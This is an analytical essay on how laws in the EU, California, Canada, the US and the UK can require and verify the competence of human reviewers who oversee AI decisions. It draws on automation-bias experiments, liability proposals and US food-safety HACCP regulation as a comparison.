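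The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but the Act sets no deadline for them. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a Commission plan to develop guidelines during 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover whether a system is high-risk in the first place. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect that classification under the draft guidelines, so the bank cannot take its scoring system out of the high-risk category by employing reviewers.

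### Four rules outside the EU

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology, in force since January 2026, apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision, analyses the output along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A business that has no such reviewer and uses the technology for a significant decision, such as whom to hire, must generally notify people and let them opt out. Businesses that already use the technology in this way have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

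The Californian wording refers to what the reviewer knows, so a certificate of attendance doesn't prove compliance. But the rule sets no test of that knowledge, and the business is the first to judge whether its reviewers have it. An employer that declares its recruiters competent avoids the notices and opt-outs, so it has a reason to assess them generously.

Canada has a more concrete but less ambitious rule for federal departments. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. It requires training that enables employees to review, explain and oversee the system, with details that vary by level. At Level III, employees must complete training courses. At Level IV, which covers decisions with very high and often irreversible effects, the courses must recur and the department must have a means of verifying completion. An auditor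 can easily check whether employees completed the courses, but completion, like the bank's attendance sheets, doesn't prove that they are competent.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI to give operators enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret and act on the system's output and manage its risks. Training should be periodic and specific to the system in use. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put this and other minimum practices in place, and it lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice after a written determination. The requirement for assessment goes beyond the Canadian text, but the memorandum doesn't define "assessment". An agency could meet the requirement with a quiz at the end of a course or with a trial on real cases, which would provide very different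 evidence of competence.

Britain comes closest to testing reviewers at work. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, advises organisations to track how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated, which brings extra safeguards for the people affected. The ICO's audit guidance also suggests what is in effect a planted-error test, in which an organisation deliberately feeds in misleading data so that an attentive reviewer should disagree with the system. The ICO only advises these measures, however, and it put its AI guidance under review after Parliament changed the rules on automated decisions in 2025.

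The table places each rule on the four rungs of evidence: training received, knowledge tests, errors caught on the job and harm prevented.

| Rule | What it requires | Evidence of competence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4) | The provider enables overseers to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | None about individual overseers |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | The deployer assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Training records at least; the wording could support a demand for tests |
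| Canada, Level IV | Recurring courses and a means of verifying completion | Training received |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Sufficient training and assessment of operators | Training received, plus a knowledge test or errors caught, depending on the assessment |
| California | A reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output | Knowledge, with no prescribed test |
| British ICO guidance | Monitoring of reviewers and exercises with misleading data | Errors caught, as a recommendation |

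Canada has the clearest proof requirement, but it covers the weakest kind of evidence, and the strongest kind appears only in guidance. The EU and California use more demanding language about competence itself but let firms decide how to establish it.

### Green's objection that people cannot do the job

Better wording would achieve little if people could not do the task. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that they largely cannot. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared what they require of people with research on how people use such tools. The research suggests that people struggle to judge the quality of algorithmic advice, often defer to it when they should not, and override it in ways that can introduce new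 errors and biases.

Green sees a second harm that follows from the first. Requiring oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who failed to catch it.

Green proposes placing the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval through a democratic process.

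One reply to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is that organisations can remove the causes of failed oversight. According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who has 60 files a day and can't see the factors behind a score lacks the relevant information and perhaps self-control, and the employer can improve both. This reply weakens the claim, but it doesn't show that any particular group of overseers can oversee algorithms effectively.

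Another reply is that humans in a decision process do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles, including giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity and slowing a process down. A reviewer who rarely catches a wrong score may still be useful to an applicant who wants an explanation. But the AI Act defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a bank could not defend its reviewers only by showing that they explain decisions and treat applicants with respect.

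Green's criticism is most damaging to rules that accept training records, because an agency can keep perfect records of training for an impossible task. An outcome duty with a real test would expose this problem. If the bank trained its reviewers well and none of them could reach the required catch rate, it would have to change the system or the job, or stop relying on reviewers as a safeguard. Green's demand for evidence before adoption has much the same effect, although a trial before launch cannot show whether the people doing the job two years later can do it well.

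### Bauer's case for liability as the signal

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) accepts that Article 14 describes a capability but doubts that regulators can verify it. They can see whether a firm assigned and trained an overseer, but Bauer calls this a poor proxy for the overseer's ability, which is invisible in the finished work and declines precisely when the AI is good. As evidence, Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee-ligament tears from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure shows that clinicians can make such errors, but it doesn't measure how well training records predict who will make them.

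Bauer's solution is to have firms stake money on the result. Suppose a bank is choosing between two contractors to review AI-drafted reports. Each report is worth €100,000 to the bank, and the AI gets 5% of them badly wrong. One contractor's staff catch 80% of the bad reports and the other's catch 20%, so 1% of all reports are bad and get through with the first contractor, and 4% with the second. Both contractors can show the same training certificates. If each had to promise €200,000 for every bad report that got through, and the bank could prove half of these failures, the better contractor would expect to pay €1,000 per report and the worse one €4,000. Imitating the better contractor's promise would be expensive for the worse one, so the bank can learn something from the promise that it can't learn from the certificates.

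The promised payment has to be larger than the loss because some failures will never be proved. If the bank can prove only half of them, it needs twice its loss for each one it proves to recover its losses on average. Bauer adds that failures are harder to prove when the tools that produce and check the work use the same underlying AI model, since both may make the same mistake. The payment must also be small enough for the contractor to afford and for a court to enforce.

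Most of Bauer's paper concerns that last limit. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Cavendish v Makdessi*, English courts have refused to enforce a payment for breach of contract if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party who would receive it. Bauer argues that preserving human oversight could be such an interest, but only if promises of large payments distinguish competent firms from others. They can do so only if firms expect courts to enforce them. The law could therefore settle into either of two stable states. Courts might enforce the promises, which would then distinguish competent firms, or they might award only the actual loss, in which case the promises would not distinguish competent firms and courts would see no reason to start enforcing them.

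A loss of insurance could push the law from the first state into the second, and restoring the insurance later might not reverse the change. Bauer points to exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026. In the model, the tipping point for England is 1.77 times the actual loss. This figure is less certain than it looks, because Bauer calibrated the parameters from legal sources and an earlier paper in the series rather than estimating them from data. A computer-checked proof confirms that the core mathematical results follow from the model's assumptions, but not that courts behave as assumed. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the preservation of human capability as a legitimate interest. Bauer also concedes that firms could avoid the trap simply by drafting the payment as a primary obligation, which falls outside the penalty rule.

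Bauer has a commercial interest in the subject and discloses it in the paper. Bauer founded and manages Aegis Compliance and Strategies, a compliance advisory firm, and wrote and published a book for practitioners that draws on the same research.

The premise that competence is invisible is too strong for repetitive work, because the ICO's exercises with misleading data would reveal it directly, before anyone was harmed. Bauer's argument is more persuasive for one-off expert work, where nobody can plant enough errors to measure a catch rate and a paying client can negotiate over the contract. Even there, an insurer might take over the risk, though Bauer notes that cover from an insurer that does not monitor the firm carries no information, however large the cover.

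Rejected loan applicants have no contract of this kind with the bank, so legislation would have to create the liability. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to prove that a product was defective and caused harm. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate applicants for a refused loan. A new law could make the bank pay for every wrong refusal that a competent reviewer would have caught. But if applicants proved only one such refusal in twenty, the bank would have to pay twenty times the loss in each proven case to bear the full cost of its mistakes.

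## Experiments on whether trained people catch AI errors

Rules that require training assume that trained overseers notice when the system is wrong. A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 came close to testing this assumption. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, more than twice as long as the one-day course at the bank. The course covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

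### Trained physicians and planted errors

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult the usual resources and were free to use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Twenty-two physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other 22 received a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received graded the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

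Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. When scored only on whether their first-choice diagnosis was right, physicians got 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages combine cases where the advice was wrong with cases where it was sound. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the physicians given flawed advice still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. But only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so some of those right answers probably came from people who never saw the error rather than from people who caught it.

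Since every participant had taken the course, the trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect these physicians from wrong advice. The training may still have helped, because untrained physicians might have done much worse, but testing that would require a trial with an untrained group.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another Pakistani trial, included such a group. Among the 58 AI-trained physicians who completed it, those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%. The two trials may have used different cases, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a physician could plausibly do better with advice that is sometimes wrong than with no advice.

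All participants in the second trial had received AI education and only their access to the model varied, so the trial did not test its conclusion that such education is critically needed. Comparing it with earlier work does not isolate the effect of education either. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, access to a language model raised physicians' median score only from 74% to 76%, which was not a significant difference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* says that AI-literacy training may strengthen the benefit of such tools. But physicians without AI scored only 42.6% in the Pakistani trial, so the physicians there had far more room to improve than those in the 2024 trial, with or without a course.

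The knee-scan study that Bauer cites, by Wang and colleagues (2023), measured automation bias differently. It used a crossover design, which compared each clinician's readings with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI. This figure is better read as an estimate of the share of the remaining errors that better oversight could remove than as a failure rate. A clinician who made 22 errors alone and 11 with AI, five of them from following the AI, would have the same 45.5% despite having halved their errors.

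Experience is another credential a law could require, and it does seem to help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results of the 2023 experiment with radiologists and mammograms by level of experience. The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced readers misread over half of these mammograms. The gap between groups was smaller in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and crowdworkers 75.5%.

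### Practice with a system that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared telling trainees that a system makes mistakes with letting them encounter some. Their participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with help from an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

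The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. They gave everyone practice on ten faults. The aid worked perfectly for half the students. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and an experimenter told them after each practice unit how well they had detected the faults.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the practised students failed to notice in time. The warned students had apparently learned from the first missed alarm what the others had learned in practice.

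For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it. Practice with missed alarms made no difference here. It had taught students to watch for missed alarms but had not made them more doubtful of the diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by Bahner, Manzey and another colleague, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them more watchful when the aid gave no alarm.

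This result makes training courses harder to design. A bank reviewer who has practised on scores that are too low for self-employed applicants may still accept a score that is too high for an applicant with forged payslips. The bank would have to include both kinds of failure in the practice files, and it can only include the kinds it knows about.

In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment on the same simulation with 88 engineering students, reported in *Misuse of automation*. Before the main session, every student had to pass a 45-minute test of finding and fixing faults without the aid. The aid then gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier followed the final diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

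The numbers are small, but everyone had shown in the entry test that they had the skill to find the fault by hand. About a fifth of those who had never seen the aid fail still accepted its mistake.

Of the 11 students who followed the bad advice, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that four of the five looked at the readings without taking them in. An inspector could therefore learn from the bank's logs that a reviewer had opened every relevant field, but not whether the reviewer had thought about any of them.

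*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this field, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". These experiments are consistent with that if "prevented" means eliminated, since some people in every group missed something. But a legislator doesn't need to eliminate the bias. Practice that cut the share of reviewers who accept a bad score from a fifth to a twentieth, as the early failure did in the simulation, would be well worth paying for.

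It is less clear how long the benefit lasts, because both experiments tested people on the day they met the failures. In the larger experiment, the early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, but their trust partly recovered as the aid kept getting things right. This suggests that a reviewer who practised on failures in January may need to see more by summer. Planted errors in the ordinary queue could provide them, so the bank's method of measuring its reviewers might also train them.

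Feedback probably matters too. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions, so a reviewer who meets a failure and gets no explanation may learn little from it. Warnings have some value even without practice, at least for novices. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. However, most of the spacecraft students who received only a warning missed the first silent failure.

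### Catching errors without rejecting good outputs

Some courses seem to help people catch more errors by unintentionally teaching them to distrust everything. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Chen and colleagues that trained people to recognise AI-generated faces. Accuracy on fake faces rose by nearly 20 percentage points, but accuracy on real ones fell by 5 points.

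If a course had the same effects on the bank's reviewers, they would catch about 10 more wrong scores and overturn about 48 more right ones in a batch of 1,000 applications with 50 wrong scores. The bank would therefore make about 38 more mistakes than before the course.

Kamali and colleagues gave 32 US government intelligence analysts a 30-minute session on telling AI-generated images from photographs. The instructor used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones to point out giveaways such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows. The analysts judged one set of 40 images before the session and another 40 afterwards. Half of them saw the two sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for learning.

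Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Most of the improvement came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points, so the analysts had not just become more suspicious. The estimate for real photographs is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 27.7. The second test came straight after the session, and about half of the images were fakes, whereas an overseer at work may see one bad output in twenty. Spotting a generated image is also a different task from spotting a bad credit score. Still, the study measured the ability an overseer needs, telling good from bad, in people whose jobs involve such judgments.

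The way people were taught may explain part of the success. Kamali and colleagues cite a study by Bray and colleagues in which written checklists of visual cues, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement. If a regulator prescribed a course's topics but not its exercises, the course could resemble those checklists.

Another approach is to leave the training as it is and change what people see. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers based these case ratings on the average judgment of three other AI models. The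 second group scored 7.6 points higher.

Both groups had training, so the cues helped beyond the training itself. The vendor of a high-risk system could build such cues into its screen. But a physician who follows the traffic light is relying on more AI models, and the light will stay green whenever those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### Mandatory training and behaviour in a hospital system

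Many evaluations of training measure only what people know afterwards. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of a two-hour AI literacy workshop for middle-school pupils, warns against relying on self-reports and recommends measuring behaviour as well. The workshop changed how the pupils used a chatbot, at least in the short term. But the study notes that pupils who know how to question an explanation may not do so when a model's answer is fluent and confident.

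Cybersecurity has the best evidence on this gap, because employers can send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate attempts to trick people into clicking a harmful link, and count the clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports such an exercise with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. It also reviews earlier studies, in which people usually scored better on security quizzes straight after training. Those gains had generally gone within four or five months, and in one study they lasted only a month. Few of the earlier studies had tested whether better quiz scores led to safer behaviour at work.

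The hospital system required every employee to take an online security course once a year, with videos and quizzes, and recorded when each person finished it. For eight months in 2023, it also sent each employee one fake phishing email a month. Employees knew these exercises happened but not when. This is about as close as research comes to checking a training requirement against an unannounced test, because the personnel system recorded when employees completed the training and the email system recorded how they responded to the fake emails.

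The training record did not usefully predict who would click. People who had completed the course within the past month clicked about as often as people who were more than a year out of date. In the statistical model, each additional 30 days since the course multiplied the estimated odds of clicking by 0.998. That is a very slight decrease, whereas the odds would rise over time if recent training helped.

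This part of the study was not a randomised experiment, and everyone had to take the course. If the course had given everyone permanent protection, people who took it recently and people who took it long ago would also have clicked equally often. The fading quiz scores make this unlikely.

The other part was randomised. Employees in four groups who clicked on a fake link landed on a training page, while those in a control group saw an error message. Over the following months, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. Differences between the emails can easily hide such a small benefit. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to holiday policy. An employer that sent the holiday email before a course and the password email after it could conclude that the course worked even if it did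 nothing. The bank could make the same mistake if it compared catch rates from two batches of planted errors without checking that they were equally hard.

The benefit was small partly because people barely looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than those who received one but did not finish it. But conscientious people may be both more likely to finish an exercise and less likely to click, so Ho and colleagues leave open how much of the difference the exercise caused. Forcing everyone to finish might not help much. Ho and colleagues also cite work by Lain and colleagues in which embedded training did no better than an email warning of consequences for failing again, which suggests that the reminder mattered more than the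 lesson.

Some of this applies to AI oversight, including the need for a control group. A record that someone completed a generic annual course is weak evidence of what they will do months later in the middle of other work, and that should be as true of a marketing assistant using a chatbot as of a nurse reading email.

The size of the effect transfers much less well to the bank. Suspicious emails interrupt hospital staff's main work, whereas the bank's reviewers are employed to find bad scores and handle 60 files a day. The reviewers therefore have more reason to pay attention to training and far more opportunity to practise what they learned. The bank can also base its exercises on one system's known faults, while phishing attackers deliberately change their methods. The hospital counted only clicks on bad links and did not measure whether staff ignored genuine emails, which would be the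 equivalent of overturning good scores. The trial is good evidence against accepting a completion record as proof of competence, but rather poor evidence about what a well-designed course for dedicated overseers could achieve.

### When the system outperforms its overseer

Anyone who looked carefully in the spacecraft simulation could work out that the aid was wrong, but overseers of the best current AI systems may not be able to do the same. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft announced a study, published in *Science*, of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the results. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while general physicians were right 22% of the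 time unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that Microsoft's comparison left out the specialists or teams who would normally handle cases as hard as those from the journal. It also reports that much of the system's ability came from the underlying models, so the lead over general physicians is likely to grow as those models improve. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. The study does not measure oversight directly, because Microsoft compared physicians with the system and did not ask them to oversee it.

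Given these scores, a general physician would find it hard to oversee the system. If the physician made an independent diagnosis and overrode the system whenever the two differed, the final diagnosis would always be the physician's, and accuracy on the hard cases would drop from 83% to 36%. If the physician never overrode the system, accuracy would stay at 83%, but the review would correct no errors.

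To improve on the system's 83% accuracy, the physician has to override it selectively and replace its wrong diagnoses with right ones. In 1,000 such cases, the system would get 170 wrong. Suppose the physician recognised all of these errors and correctly diagnosed 36% of those cases, which is generous because they are probably the hardest. That would add 61 correct diagnoses, but the physician would lose the gain by also overturning about 7% of the system's 830 correct diagnoses.

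Experiments that paired physicians with AI had similar results. In the Pakistani trial that compared physicians with and without a language model, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but did not automatically do better than the AI alone. Medical Economics reports research in which an AI system that outperformed people did significantly worse when a human checker was added. It names algorithm aversion as one cause and notes that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

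If the model is usually better than the physician, following it is a sensible habit. In the trial with planted errors, the researchers chose the cases in which that habit would fail. A course that only taught physicians to defer less might have improved their scores on those cases but made them worse doctors when they used the unaltered model.

Competence then has to mean something narrower than outperforming the system, such as recognising failures that a person can check without solving the whole case. A physician might notice that a blood result belongs to another patient, that the diagnosis conflicts with something the patient told a nurse, or that the system has never been tested on children this young. The physician would also have to leave the system's other conclusions alone, even when they look surprising.

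Training can plausibly supply some of this. The intelligence analysts learned to flag fewer real photographs as fake, and the engineering students learned to watch for one specific failure. In both cases the instructors already knew the right answers. A hospital could build similar exercises from cases in which the system was wrong and surgery, a biopsy or later illness revealed the true diagnosis. It would have to keep collecting such cases, because a new version of the model may fail on different ones.

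Even after a very good course, a general physician would still be unable to recognise some errors at the time, and more hours of training would do little to change that. A hospital might instead send the riskiest cases to specialists, or show reviewers where other models disagree, as in the traffic-light trial.

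## Food safety: hazard plans, contamination limits and tests of managers' knowledge

American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that misses bacteria. Laboratory tests find bacteria, but Coglianese and Lazer explain that the results can arrive after perishable meat has had to leave the plant, and that contamination can vary widely within a single lot. In the 1990s, US regulators therefore began to require firms to analyse and control their own hazards, under a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

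The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied HACCP to seafood and later to juice. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) adopted it for meat and poultry in 1996, and its Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) enforces it. The USDA combined HACCP, which is a process duty, with contamination limits, which are outcome duties.

### A hazard plan for fresh tuna

Suppose a company buys fresh tuna from fishing boats and cuts it into chilled steaks. If the fish gets too warm after it is caught, bacteria produce histamine, which can make people ill and survives cooking. The seafood rule (eCFR, *Fish and Fishery Products*, 1995, as it stood in July 2026) requires the company to deal with this hazard in several steps.

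The company first lists the hazards that are reasonably likely to occur without controls, including those that arise before the fish reaches the plant. It then identifies its critical control points, the steps at which it can prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For histamine, these might be accepting the fish at the dock and storing it in the cold room. For each point, the company sets a critical limit, such as a maximum temperature of 4°C, and decides how and how often to check it. Staff must write down the actual temperature rather than just tick a box.

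If the cold room warms to 9°C, the company must keep unsafe fish off the market and correct the cause. Unless it already has a suitable plan for this kind of failure, it must also hold the fish until somebody with adequate training or experience has judged whether it is fit to sell. The company has to calibrate its thermometers and check customer complaints for signs of a failed control, but it does not have to test the finished steaks. It must reassess its hazard plan at least once a year, or sooner if something relevant changes, such as its source of tuna.

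If a company is required to have a hazard plan but does not have or implement one, the law treats its fish as "adulterated", even if the fish is harmless. Failing to follow a required process therefore carries the kind of penalty that people usually associate with a bad result.

Under section 123.10 of the rule, only a trained person may develop the plan, reassess it, or review the records. This person, who can be an outside consultant, must have successfully completed training at least equivalent to a standard curriculum that the FDA recognises, or have gained equivalent knowledge through work. The FDA has recognised the Seafood HACCP Alliance's programme, according to the *Seafood HACCP Alliance FAQ's* published by the Association of Food and Drug Officials. In the online version that the association describes, participants work through 12 modules at their own pace and then take a second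 segment to earn a certificate.

The clause mixes the two kinds of duty. Completing a course is enough, but experience counts only if it produced the required knowledge. The clause sets no examination for people who rely on experience, so a fish processor with 20 years on the dock may have to persuade an inspector that the work taught them as much as the course's 12 modules would have.

The worker who takes the tuna's temperature needs no HACCP training under this clause. The plan sets a temperature limit based on an expert's knowledge of histamine, and the worker only has to compare the thermometer reading with it. A trained person must review the readings within a week. A bank could set similar limits for part of its credit reviewers' work, for example by requiring them to refer every file in which the income used by the scoring system differs from the payslips by more than 10%. It could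 not write such a rule for faults it has not yet identified, and it needs the reviewers' own judgment most for those.

### Poor plans and falling contamination

Three years after the seafood rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply with it, according to FDA data that Coglianese and Lazer report. The FDA could inspect each processor only once a year, and each inspection covered a single product line. In about half of the inspections that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

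The USDA had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, yet the hazard plans there were no better. When it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. The 47 plants were slightly less than 1% of the total, so they may not have been typical. The plants' regular inspectors could judge only whether a firm was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

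The inspectors were overseers too, and their old skills did not fit their new job. A supervisor judging banks' plans for overseeing AI would have the same trouble if it sent people trained to check paperwork. It would need people who understood both scoring models and how reviewers fail.

Coglianese and Lazer point out that because a firm knows its own risks better than an inspector does, it can also omit from its plan a hazard that the inspector is unlikely to notice, and it has particular reason to do so if the hazard would be expensive to fix.

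Meanwhile, food seemed to be getting safer. Salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, became about 10 to 60% less common in the meat and poultry the USDA sampled, depending on the product. The combined incidence of seven bacterial infections the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

An incomplete plan may be much better than none, since a plant can overlook one hazard and control several others. The contamination limits, which the USDA introduced alongside the plans, may have caused most of the improvement. Or food might have become safer without either. Supermarkets and restaurant chains could have demanded cleaner meat, plants could have bought better equipment for commercial reasons, and people could have started cooking burgers more thoroughly. A comparison of the years before and after the rule would include the effects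 of any such changes.

To separate the rule's effect from other causes, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. If the same infections had fallen by 15% in a similar country without HACCP, a fall of 23% would suggest an effect of about eight percentage points. Coglianese and Lazer describe the figures as limited before-and-after estimates that do not control for other factors, and they make no causal claim.

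### Juice and oysters

The FDA's juice rule has had a better evaluation. It took effect in 2002, 2003 or 2004, depending on the size of the business (Vojdani, 2008). In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) applied a method called difference-in-differences to CDC data from 1998 to 2008. This method subtracts the change over time in a group that a rule does not cover from the change in the group that it does. If illnesses from juice fell by 600 a year while illnesses in the comparison group fell by 100, the estimated effect would be 500 fewer illnesses a year.

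Minor and Parrett's estimate was close to that, at between 462 and 508 fewer illnesses a year from products containing juice. They also found that the benefits compared favourably with the estimated cost. Their method removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a general improvement in refrigeration. It assumes that illnesses in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is hard to check for outbreaks because a single large one can account for most of a year's total.

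This is much stronger evidence than the early figures for meat, but it does not show that planning alone works, because the juice rule, though management-based, also sets a performance standard. Processors must treat juice so that the number of the most resistant relevant bacteria falls by a factor of 100,000. The standard works for juice because a processor can show in a laboratory that a given time and temperature achieves the reduction, and then monitor only the time and temperature.

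Raw oysters are much harder to make safe. Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* argues that HACCP failed for oysters because processors had no control point where they could remove the contamination, and reports that illnesses from oysters had nearly doubled by 2011. This is another before-and-after comparison, so it cannot prove that the rule had no effect. The argument about control points is more convincing, because a plan can only organise controls that exist. Likewise, a hospital could write a good plan for overseeing a diagnostic system and still have no step at which a general physician could recognise the system's subtlest errors.

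### Supreme Beef and the contamination it bought

The USDA's limits on Salmonella required meat plants to achieve a specific outcome. For ground beef, no more than 7.5% of samples could test positive, a figure based on how common Salmonella was nationally. A plant that failed three consecutive series of tests would lose its federal inspectors, and without inspection it could not legally sell meat.

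Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, failed its tests badly, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001). In the first series, which began in November 1998, 47% of samples were positive. In the second, 20.8% were, although the company said its own tests on parallel samples had found only 7.5%. Five weeks into the third series, FSIS warned that the plant was going to fail again. The company promised to meet the limit within 180 days but did not explain how, and it sued on the day FSIS planned to withdraw its inspectors.

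Supreme Beef argued that the Salmonella was already in the meat when it arrived at the plant. The company bought beef trimmings, which carried more Salmonella than other cuts. The USDA did not dispute either point, but replied that a company that chooses riskier meat needs stronger controls.

The court sided with the company. The law let the USDA act against meat that insanitary conditions at a plant might have "rendered injurious to health". The judges read "rendered" to mean a change that happens while the plant handles the meat. They did not count Salmonella as making raw meat injurious in itself, because normal cooking kills it. Since FSIS tested only the finished product, it could not tell how much of the contamination came from the plant and how much from the supplier. The judges rejected the standard because it regulated what the company bought, not simply because it measured Salmonella.

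Suppose one grinder receives beef in which 40% of samples are contaminated and sells beef in which 20% are. Another receives beef at 5% and sells it at 7%. Under the 7.5% limit, the first grinder fails even though it halved the contamination, and the second passes even though it added to it.

But the ruling depended on the wording of one statute, and there were good policy reasons for the USDA's position. Salmonella in undercooked burgers makes people ill wherever it came from. A limit on contamination in the finished product gives a grinder a reason to change suppliers or write a similar limit into its contracts. It can therefore be reasonable to hold a firm responsible for a result that is partly due to its inputs, if the law is meant to make the firm responsible for choosing them.

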